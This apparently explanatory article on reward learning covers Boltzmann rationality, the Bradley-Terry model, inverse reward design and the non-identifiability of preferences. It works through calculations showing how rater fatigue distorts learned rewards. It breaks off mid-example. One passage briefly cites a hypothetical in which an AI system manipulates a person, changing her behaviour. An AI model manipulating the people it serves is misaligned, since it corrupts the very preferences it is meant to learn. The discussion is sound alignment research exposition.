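# Inferring preferences when people's mode of reasoning changes with context

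## How machines learn rewards from people, and what they assume about the person

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what people want from what they choose. The methods produce a *reward function*, a numerical description of those wants, and engineers then train a robot or a chatbot to score highly on it. Engineers use these methods because they can seldom write the function down themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise either job done well, but it is hard to define "done well" in terms of a robot's sensors. Inferring wants from choices requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their choices, and most systems apply one such assumption to the whole dataset.

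Suppose a *rater*, a person paid or asked to judge an AI system's outputs, compares pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer is long and careful and the other is short and sloppy. She picks the careful answer in 88 of 100 pairs in the morning, but in only 62 of 100 similar pairs at the end of a long shift. She may want the same thing as before and be making more mistakes. She may have stopped reading long answers to the end, and so lean towards short ones. Or a day of reading chatbot prose may have changed how much she values length and care. The company collecting her labels has 200 of them and usually no record of which of these happened.

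The numbers above are invented, but raters' habits do change over a job. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people who labelled texts for sentiment in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh. The trend was steady for two of them and weaker for the third. People who label without much thought would be expected to produce longer runs, but longer runs don't prove that these raters were doing so.

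### Learning from demonstrations

The older way of learning a reward function is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, called demonstrations, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. In the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Travellers did not have to state these preferences, because they could be inferred from the trips. Route recommendations improved by 16 to 24 percent.

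"Makes sense" needs a definition. Early work took demonstrators to be optimal, which is awkward, since a single wrong turn then counts as proof that the driver wanted to go that way. The field soon moved to a rule under which better options are more likely without being certain. This is the *Boltzmann rule*. If a person chooses an option $c$ from a set $C$, and $r(c)$ is the reward of that option, then

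$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The *rationality coefficient*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the option she values more. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as it grows her choices approach perfect. (Papers on chatbot training often use β instead for the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.) For tasks with many steps, the total reward that follows from an action replaces $r(c)$. The standard method therefore also assumes that the person looks ahead to the end of the task, as Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*.

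The exponential has more than one justification, and they differ on what β measures. Economists derived the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but that the observer sees only some of what they see. Rawat and Rust show that if the unseen part follows a certain bell-like distribution, these choices look random to the observer in exactly the way the formula describes. A low β then reflects the observer's ignorance. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives the formula from a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. The lower her standards, the lower her β, so β describes the person. Researchers in reward learning mostly use this second interpretation, which is the natural one for a tired rater, but the formula fits both.

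### Learning from comparisons

With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann rule shrinks to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B))}$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It uses the difference between two options' rewards to predict how often a person picks one over the other, much as chess's Elo system uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

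Christiano and colleagues applied the model to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and chose the clip that looked better. One network learned to assign rewards that predicted these choices, and another learned to act to earn those rewards. About an hour of human judgement was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

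Chatbots get much of their manner from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which developed from this method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Raters then compare its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Other AI systems now supply many of the comparisons, at less than a cent each, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more. Leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert.

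### What β does

Suppose a careful answer is worth 2 points more than a sloppy one in the rater's reward function. With β at 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives her a 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88 percent, chance of picking the careful answer, which matches her morning record. With β at 0.25, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 percent, which matches her evening record. At β = 0 she would pick the careful answer half the time, and at β = 3 nearly always. A drop in β from 1 to 0.25 can therefore explain the whole difference between morning and evening, with no change in what she wants.

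The formula, however, depends only on the product of β and the reward gap, so a gap of 2 with β at 0.25 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.5 with β at 1. An engineer who fixes β at 1 will infer from the evening labels that the labeler cares a quarter as much about careful answers then. *Pooling* the two sessions, which means fitting one reward function and one choice model to all the labels, gives a gap of about 1.1 and predicts that she picks the careful answer 75 percent of the time, a rate that matches neither session.

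Holding β at 1 is common practice. The reward-model formula in Lambert's textbook has no β in it, which amounts to the same thing. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, list several well-known papers that leave β out, the one by Christiano and colleagues among them, and several more that pick one constant by rule of thumb. (They also find that guessing β too high does more harm than guessing it too low.)

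Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that a contractor answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the right answer is obvious. The model therefore never predicts more than a 95 percent chance that a contractor picks the better clip, however large the gap between the two. But the 10 percent is also a constant, the same for the first pair as for the last. Contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, at three to five seconds a pair, and the experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

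### Inverse reward design

Sometimes a designer writes a reward function and gets it slightly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, much as it would treat a demonstration. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. This works in her tests, but the robot is then used in a place that also contains lava, which Alice never thought about. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

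Inverse reward design handles the case as follows.

1. Alice writes a *proxy reward* with a particular training environment in mind, and the system knows which environment that was.
2. The system works out how a robot pursuing the proxy would behave in that training environment.
3. It considers many candidates for Alice's true reward. For each one, it calculates how much true reward the behaviour from step 2 would earn in training.
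4. It computes how likely Alice was to write this proxy if that candidate were what she really wanted. The likelihood grows exponentially with the return from step 3:

$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{expected true return of the proxy's behaviour in training})$$

5. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the candidates, and the robot plans with the whole spread of candidates in view.

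Step 4 is the Boltzmann rule once more. Alice is the chooser, and her options are all the proxies she might have written.

Suppose two candidate rewards agree about dirt, grass and the target, but lava is harmless under one and disastrous under the other. The training environment had no lava, so the behaviour that any proxy produces there earns the same return under both candidates, and Alice's choice of proxy is not evidence for one over the other. The robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start, and if it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, it avoids the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach on grid maps in which 5 percent of the cells were lava, and their robots drove into lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. This held even when the robot had only raw measurements and no lava sensor, although the task became much harder when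 Alice's reward relied on a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and target. The drawback is that such a robot also avoids unforeseen things that are good.

The fixed β in step 4 sets how close to optimal the system assumes Alice is as a designer. Under one of the paper's approximations, the robot acts as though it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces. β doesn't affect the lava question, because the two candidates tie at any value, but it does affect the things Alice tested, such as how long a detour is worth taking to avoid a patch of grass. If she set the grass penalty at two in the morning and made it far too small, the system gives that number as much weight as one she chose with a clear head. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they use a simple model of the designer's errors, which treats them as independent draws from a single distribution,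 and they leave systematic errors to later work.

Later work has kept the single β even when the designer's task lasts longer. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system repeatedly proposes new environments and the designer revises the proxy. The likelihood adds up the returns across all the environments so far, multiplying each by the same β. It therefore doesn't account for the possibility that the designer may be more practised, or more tired of the task, by her tenth revision than she was at her first.

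### Other kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues show that the same rule covers many kinds of human behaviour once one specifies the options the person had and what each would mean for the robot's conduct. For example, a person can press a robot's off switch, which means that the robot stays where it is, or leave it alone, which means that the robot carries on. If she presses it, the robot can learn that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. Spoken instructions, shoves to a robot's arm and the state of a room fit the same scheme. If a room has a paved path next to an untrodden carpet, the people who live there have presumably been walking round the carpet on purpose.

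Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. Each piece has its own β, so the formula can represent a person whose reliability changes from one moment to the next, but researchers have mostly not used this flexibility. Ghosal and colleagues argue for measuring β separately for each type of feedback, because answering a comparison is often easier than giving a demonstration, though the β for each type would still stay the same throughout the day.

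*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to the present subject. It separates a person's first demonstrations from later ones that the robot requests to fill a gap, on the grounds that people attend to different features in the two cases. It gives each batch its own set of rationality coefficients but uses the same reward function for both. The boundary between the batches is known because the robot made the request, whereas there is no record of when a rater gets tired.

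### Modes, and three ways a person can change

The *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into actions, including all her biases and limits. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, treat it as a function that takes in a reward and returns a way of behaving. They model a range of imperfect planners by changing one part of the standard planning equation at a time. Boltzmann noise changes the step where the person picks the best action, so that she sometimes picks a worse one. Other changes make her short-sighted, too optimistic about the chance of good outcomes, or more sensitive to losses.

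A *mode of reasoning*, or *mode*, is a temporary setting of the planner, such as alert or tired. Some changes of mode affect only the noise in the person's choices, and others bias them in a particular direction. Neither kind is a change in what the person wants.

A **scale change** alters only β. For example, after a bad night's sleep, a man at the supermarket joins the slower queue more often than usual. He still wants to get home as much as ever, and he doesn't favour the left-hand or right-hand queue.

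A **bias change** pushes choices in a particular direction, or shortens planning, while the reward function stays the same. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping and misses a cheaper pack nearby with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both packs concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. If she overlooks the cheaper pack only when she is in a hurry, being in a hurry has caused a bias change.

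The other variety is shortened planning. Kim and colleagues modelled people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway, using a fixed reward function and a planning depth that varied from moment to moment. On episodes held back from training, their model predicted 64.7 percent of actions in the crossing task and 71.8 percent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method. These results are decent evidence that planning depth varies, but weaker evidence that the reward stayed fixed, because that assumption was built into the model.

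A **taste change** is a change in the reward function itself. For example, a woman visits a slaughterhouse and stops wanting meat. Neither the sausages she bought last month nor the tofu she buys now is a mistake, because each matches what she wanted at the time.

Three different changes could explain the rater's evening labels, since each would lead her to pick the careful answer 62 percent of the time. Her β may have fallen to 0.25. β may instead have stayed at 1 while reluctance to read took 1.5 points off every long answer, cutting a gap of 2 to 0.5. Or the gap in her reward function may have shrunk to 0.5. Showing her different pairs would help a little to distinguish these explanations. If the careful answer were the shorter one, reluctance to read would widen the gap to 3.5 and she would pick it about 97 percent of the time, while with a lower β she would still pick it 62 percent of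 the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that depends on the rater's current state. This is general enough to cover all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but has no measurements yet. Its argument about large datasets is still useful. If raters' states vary evenly around a stable preference, the effects average out as labels accumulate, but if the same strain biases many raters in the same direction, more labels will not remove the bias. Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" is reassuring if raters mostly undergo scale changes, but much less so otherwise. He lists how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences as an open question.

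Even when the circumstances are fully known, it can be unclear whether a person's reasoning or preferences have changed. Suppose a woman does her weekly shopping while hungry and buys pastries and crisps instead of her usual vegetables. Hunger may have made her careless, so that she chose more or less at random. It may have made her short-sighted, so that she shopped for the next hour although she still wanted a week of proper dinners. Or she may value rich food more when she is hungry, in which case she bought the right things. One could also make hunger an input to the reward function and say that nothing about her changed.

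A grocery service planning next week's delivery has to choose one of these accounts, even though the receipt is the same under all of them. Similarly, in the catalogue by Chan and colleagues, a loss-averse planner behaves exactly like a perfect planner with a different reward function. In general, many combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour.

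## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from ways of reasoning

Any possible reward function can fit a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable way of reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for a learner who already knows what the person would do in every situation that could arise. More observation can't help such a learner separate what the person wants from how she acts on it.

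### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a *planner-reward pair*, $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ turns her reward function $R$ into a *policy*, a rule for what she does in every situation. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Any reward function $R$ belongs to a compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner $p$ that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, so $p(R) = \pi$. For example, a man who salts his porridge every morning might like salt and act sensibly, or he might hate salt and have a planner that makes him add it anyway. Watching him at lunch doesn't help, because the second planner can reproduce what he does there too.

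A helper also can't rule out a large shortfall by compromising between the candidate reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy the helper follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Why simple explanations do not help

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and the obvious remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. They then give three pairs that are absurd as accounts of a person but very short to write down:

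1. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs $\pi$ regardless. She wants nothing and merely goes through the motions.
2. The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Everything she does is exactly what she wants.
3. The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and never fails to do it.

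Each of the three degenerate pairs can be written as a program for $\pi$ plus a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward gives back $\pi$.

A realistic pair of preferences and way of reasoning probably takes longer to describe, since it also has to include which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy contains only the bids, but a realistic pair also has to include how much of each bid came from the irrelevant number and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

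The other half of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Every compatible pair $(p, R)$ has a counterpart $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that flips the sign of its input and then does what $p$ does. The two flips cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the flips add very little complexity. Even a learner that found the right pair would therefore have no reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer it to the one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

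One could change the measure of simplicity by choosing a programming language in which the right pair is very short, but that requires knowing the right pair beforehand. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above, but one can get round this by dividing all situations into two groups and using the first pair in one group and the second in the other. This describes a person with two modes, one in which she wants nothing and one in which she is always right.

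### Normative assumptions

To favour some reward-planner pairs over others, a learner needs an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption* and connect it to Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People make such assumptions constantly. When a friend runs for a train and misses it, we don't infer that she wanted to miss it, and most onlookers would agree.

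The Boltzmann rule is a strong normative assumption. With a positive β, it implies that a person values most whatever she picks most often. A looser version starts from the Boltzmann rule and lets the planner depart from it to fit the data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn a planner in 2019 and found significant practical difficulties.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning can help when their behaviour fits more than one set of preferences. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is going by the odds, which strongly favour her. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and is going by his manner, which suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact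 opposites, but the call fits both. Reading the procedure in her head to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner would resolve the ambiguity, but one would still have to assume which part of the procedure represented the cards.

### When the planner can change from moment to moment

Armstrong and Mindermann also work through a small case that fits modes well. Every situation comes in two versions, which differ only in how the person behaves. In their example, an AI system has manipulated her in the second version, but the two versions could equally be "alert" and "tired". If she behaves differently in each, three explanations fit her behaviour among the planners and rewards they consider. She may be rational in both versions but want different things when tired. She may want the same things in both, but have a planner whose choices do not depend on her wants when she is tired. Or her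 wants may change and her tired planner's choices may not depend on them, but happen to match them anyway. Her behaviour rules out only the explanation in which her planner and her wants both stay the same.

That case has one known boundary between two modes. Without a known boundary, far more explanations fit the same choices. Suppose the rater labels 200 pairs, and no answer appears in more than one pair. Suppose also that she has two modes and can switch after any pair. In the first mode she picks the answer she values more, and in the second the answer she values less. Then any reward function without ties fits her labels perfectly, if we assume she was in the first mode wherever her pick agrees with it and in the second wherever it disagrees. There are $2^{200}$ ways to decide which answer she prefers in each pair, about $10^{60}$, and each fits the labels with a different assignment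 of modes to pairs.

Requiring one shared reward function for the whole day doesn't reduce this number, because each of those explanations already has a single reward function. The requirement starts to matter once the learner knows the planners. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) study two agents who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates or face different environments. If those rates or environments differ in a suitable way, the agents' combined behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant, which one agent's behaviour alone may not do. One person who switches between a patient mode and an impatient mode could stand in for both agents, so a change of mode can help the learner. But the learner would need to know both discount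 rates and which choices belong to which mode, and the person's tastes would have to stay the same.

Allowing only a **few modes** assumes that states like tiredness have a handful of fixed settings, when they may well vary by degree. This assumption achieves little by itself, since two modes were enough to fit anything, but it works better with **persistence**. If the rater changes mode at most once in the day, only 400 sequences of modes are possible, and most reward functions fit none of them. Persistence is a fair assumption about fatigue, which builds up over hours, but a poor one about distraction, since a phone can buzz during one pair and not the next.

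None of this rules out the mirror image, in which the two modes are swapped and the reward function is reversed, because it produces the same choices with the same number of switches. To exclude it, one has to assume that β is never negative, meaning that she has no mode in which she reliably picks what she likes less. This assumption is very reasonable, but it is still normative.

An outside signal of the mode, such as the time of day or a record of sleep, shows where one mode ends and another begins without relying on the choices. This assumes that the signal tracks changes in how people reason (the planner), not in what they want (the reward), much as economists assume that changing how a choice is framed doesn't change preferences. Hours worked may meet this assumption for a rater, but hours since the last meal might not for a shopper, who may really want richer food when hungry. The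 signal also doesn't show which of two modes to trust more.

### β and the size of the reward

Suppose the company accepts all of these restrictions. It has one rater, a morning session and an evening session, and a β that is never negative. It still can't tell whether she became less reliable or cared less, since only the product of β and the reward gap matters. The same is true with any number of options. Multiply every reward by a positive number $k$, add a constant $b$, and divide β by $k$:

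$$\frac{\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{k}\,(k\,r(c) + b)\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{k}\,(k\,r(c') + b)\right)} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The $k$s cancel, and the constant drops out because it appears in every term. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) encounters the same problem with pairs of players in competitive games, where a rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

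Researchers usually fix the size of the reward by convention. Virk and colleagues set the length of the vector of reward weights to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes a person's weights on different qualities sum to 1, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. Once the size is fixed, β has a definite value, provided that the choices vary enough to separate the weights and aren't all random. Assuming the wrong size does limited harm. When Virk and colleagues assumed sizes from a tenth to ten times the true one, their estimate of β's inverse was off in proportion, but they recovered the relative weights about equally well at every size.

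For one person in one mode, whether to fix the size of the reward or β is just a convention, like choosing between metres and feet, but across two modes the choice is an assumption about her. If the company fixes the size of the reward separately in each session, it assumes that she cares as much in the evening as in the morning, and any overall weakening of her choices will show up as a lower β. If it fixes β instead, the same weakening will show up as her caring less.

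The data can show whether the weights weakened in proportion. Suppose the weights estimated from the morning labels are 2 for care and 1 for politeness. Evening weights of 0.5 and 0.25 are consistent with β falling to a quarter of its morning value, or with a rater who cares a quarter as much about everything. Evening weights of 0.5 and 1 can't come from a fall in β alone, because that would have shrunk both weights.

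### When β depends on the situation

The simplest case of a varying β is one where it depends only on the person's situation, or *state*, $s$: say she is alert at her desk and tired in her kitchen. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a *discount factor* γ per step. Her choices follow

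$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta(s)\, Q^*(s,a)\right)$$

The learner assumes a constant $\beta_0$ and looks for values $\hat{Q}$ that reproduce these probabilities. Some always exist. With unlimited data, the learner's values must satisfy

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = k(s)\, Q^*(s,a) + c(s), \qquad k(s) = \frac{\beta(s)}{\beta_0}$$

where $c(s)$ can be anything, since adding the same amount to every action in a state doesn't affect the choice between them. As long as β(s) is positive, the action with the highest $Q^*$ also has the highest $\hat{Q}$, so the learner gets the best action right in every state.

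To see what happens to the reward, let $V^*(s)$ be the value of the best action in $s$, and let $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. This is zero for the best action and negative for a mistake, by the amount the mistake costs. Choosing $c(s) = (1 - k(s))\,V^*(s)$ and working back from values to rewards gives

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) + (k(s) - 1)\, A^*(s,a)$$

The learned reward is correct for the best actions, and it multiplies the loss from every mistake in state $s$ by $k(s)$. If $k$ is the same in every state, this only changes the scale, but if $k$ varies, mistakes look less serious in the states where she was tired.

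Suppose a woman writes to a client in the morning, with β at 1, and makes dinner in the evening, with β at 0.25. A careful letter is worth 2 points more to her than a hasty one, and a proper dinner is worth 4 points more than a ready meal. She writes the careful letter 88 percent of the time and cooks the proper dinner 73 percent of the time. A learner that holds β at 1 infers a gap of 2 points for the letter and 1 point for the dinner. An assistant trained on the inferred reward would still write careful letters and cook proper dinners, which is what she wants.

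Then she gets a new job, and careful letters take so long that they leave time only for a ready meal. Her own reward function gives 4 points for writing a hasty letter and cooking, but only 2 for writing a careful letter and eating a ready meal. The learned reward gives 2 points for the careful letter and 1 for the hasty one, so the assistant writes the careful letter and she eats a ready meal.

Even with the right β, a recovered reward can fail in a new environment. Standard methods recover a reward only up to *potential shaping*, which means adding $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where Φ is any function of the state. This changes nothing in the original environment, because the additions cancel along any path except for a fixed starting amount. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that new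 environments require more, namely knowing the reward up to a constant. In the dinner example, the two gaps are enough to predict the choices, so the error there comes entirely from the wrong β.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors a learner's model of the person can contain while the learned reward still meets one of two standards. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

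A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule meets the weaker standard if and only if the person's real planner satisfies two conditions, whatever her reward function is. She must take every action with positive probability, and her most probable actions in every state must be exactly the optimal ones. A positive β(s) satisfies both conditions, which agrees with the derivation. A β(s) of zero fails because it makes all actions equally likely. The conditions also cover a β that varies unseen within a state. If she is alert on some visits to the kitchen and tired on others, the better option is still more likely on every visit, and therefore on average.

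The learner meets the stricter standard if and only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a β that is the same in every state. The learner may be wrong about the value of β by any amount, and β may even depend on the person's reward function, but it can't differ between the desk and the kitchen. In the example, the learner ranks "careful letter, ready meal" above "hasty letter, proper dinner", but the person would rank them the other way round.

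The weaker guarantee assumes that a person values each action as if she will choose perfectly afterwards. But someone who knows she will be too tired to cook may sensibly buy a ready meal at noon, and a learner would infer that she likes ready meals. The guarantee also doesn't cover learners based on *maximum causal entropy*, a popular alternative that models the person as if she valued variety in her choices. For these learners, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of each action's observed probability is a reward that fits. Suppose she picks A over B 60 percent of the time. B ends the task, while A leads to a second choice, which she makes when tired and splits close to 50:50. A then gets a total reward of log 0.6 + log 0.5, or −1.20, and B gets log 0.4, or −0.92, so a system maximising this reward picks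 B even though she picks A more often.

Bias changes break the conditions more easily than scale changes do. The rater who was reluctant to read long answers still picked the careful answer more often than the sloppy one. If the original gap had been 1 instead of 2, the same 1.5-point reluctance would have made her pick the sloppy answer more often, and the learner would have inferred the opposite of her preference. A low β makes this reversal more likely if the bias acts on the choice itself. With β at 0.01 and a gap of 2, she picks the better answer 50.5 percent of the time, so a habit that lowers this by one percentage point would make her pick the worse answer more often.

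Errors about patience are more serious still. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate showed that assuming the wrong discount factor rules out even the weaker guarantee, but they expected a nearly correct one to give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that it may not. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. If the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they consider very large. This holds for any model that is indifferent to potential shaping, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

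Potential shaping explains why even a small error in the discount factor isn't safe. Two people with a discount factor of 0.99 behave identically if their rewards differ only by $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state. For a system that plans with 0.98, only a difference of $0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ would be harmless, so the remaining $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ counts as a real reward for reaching $s'$. If $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000, that is 10 points. Because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, the two people's rewards can lead the system to very different plans, but the learner has to return the same reward for both because their behavior is identical.

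The same holds for errors about dynamics, meaning what the person's actions lead to. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance, her behaviour depends only on their average reward, so adding 100 points to one outcome and taking 100 from the other changes nothing. If the chances are really 51 and 49 percent, the same adjustment changes the average by 2 points. Context can also change parts of her planning other than β. A tired driver who misjudges how long a detour takes uses the wrong dynamics, and a hungry shopper who thinks only of the next hour uses a different discount factor.

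These theorems describe worst cases, some of which involve rewards that few people could have, such as the one with a potential of 1,000. Restricting the learner to plausible reward functions may rule out those cases. However, the negative results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cover a very wide class of models, and a restriction helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) obtain more reassuring error bounds under stronger assumptions, including that a single reward function fits the data best.

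## Calculations and simulations of what a misjudged mode does to the learned reward

A worked example shows how large the errors can be for a person with ordinary preferences. Suppose a rater's β is 2 when she is alert and 0.2 when she is tired, a wider gap than the one between the earlier morning and evening sessions. The learner assumes that β is always 2, and it has unlimited labels, so there is no sampling error. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rater whose β changes.

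### Alert and tired labels mixed together

Suppose half the labels on every kind of pair come from each mode. When one answer is better by 1 point, the Bradley-Terry formula has her picking it 88 percent of the time when alert and 55 percent when tired. Pooling gives 71.5 percent. The learner converts this rate back into a gap by taking the log-odds and dividing by the β it assumes:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{0.715}{0.285} \approx 0.46$$

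The same steps for larger gaps give these results:

| True gap | Picks the better answer when alert | When tired | Pooled | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 55% | 72% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 65% | 82% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 100% | 88% | 94% | 1.38 |

The learner still ranks the gaps correctly, because a larger gap always produces a higher pooled rate, but it gets their proportions wrong. A gap three times as large is inferred to be only 1.7 times as large, because her rate when alert is already close to 100 percent at a gap of 3, and beyond that only her rate when tired still rises. For very small gaps the learner infers about 0.55 of the true size, while each extra point on a very large gap adds only about 0.1 to the inferred size.

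This matters when the system must weigh a large benefit against a small one. Suppose an assistant can give an answer that is certain to be 1 point better than its usual one, or try an approach with a 40 percent chance of being 3 points better and otherwise no better. The rater would prefer the gamble, which is worth 1.2 points to her on average. Under the learned reward, the gamble is worth 0.31 and the safe answer 0.46, so the assistant would choose the safe answer unless the gamble's chance of success were above 60 percent.

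The table treats each kind of pair separately, but a real reward model has to give every answer a single score. If four answers are each 1 point apart, the three steps of 0.46 put the best answer 1.38 above the worst, while direct comparisons of those two give a difference of 0.76. The model will learn a difference somewhere in between, which fits neither kind of comparison well. Choosing a different fixed β doesn't help, because the pooled choices match a β of 0.92 at a gap of 1 point and 0.51 at a gap of 3.

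### Tiredness that goes with the topic

The problem is milder when the modes are mixed evenly over all topics. Suppose instead that the rater judges pairs that differ in helpfulness in the morning, when she is alert, and pairs that differ in safety at the end of the day, when she is tired. She values each at 1 point per unit.

For a one-unit difference in helpfulness, she picks the better answer 88 percent of the time, and the learner correctly infers a weight of 1. For a one-unit difference in safety, she picks the better answer 55 percent of the time, and the learner infers a weight of ½ ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.1. The learner therefore weights helpfulness ten times as heavily as safety, although her true weights are equal.

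Now consider a change to the chatbot that adds one unit of helpfulness and costs five units of safety. Her own reward for this is 1 − 5, or −4. The learned reward is 1 − 0.5, or +0.5, so training will push the chatbot towards it. (If she had rated safety in the morning and helpfulness in the evening, the chatbot would have become absurdly cautious instead.)

The usual checks don't catch this error. If the company tested the reward model on held-back labels, the model would predict 88 percent on the helpfulness pairs and 55 percent on the safety pairs, and both predictions would be exactly right. The labels on each topic fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so collecting more in the same way only adds more certainty about the ten-to-one ratio. Skalse and Abate's guarantee that a wrong β preserves the ranking of policies doesn't apply, because β differs by topic.

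### Tiredness that adds a lean

In both examples so far, tiredness is a scale change. Suppose it also causes a bias change, the reluctance to read described earlier, which lowers her log-odds of picking the longer answer by 1.5. If the longer answer is better by 1 point, she still picks it 88 percent of the time when alert. When she is tired, her log-odds are 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, so she picks it 21 percent of the time.

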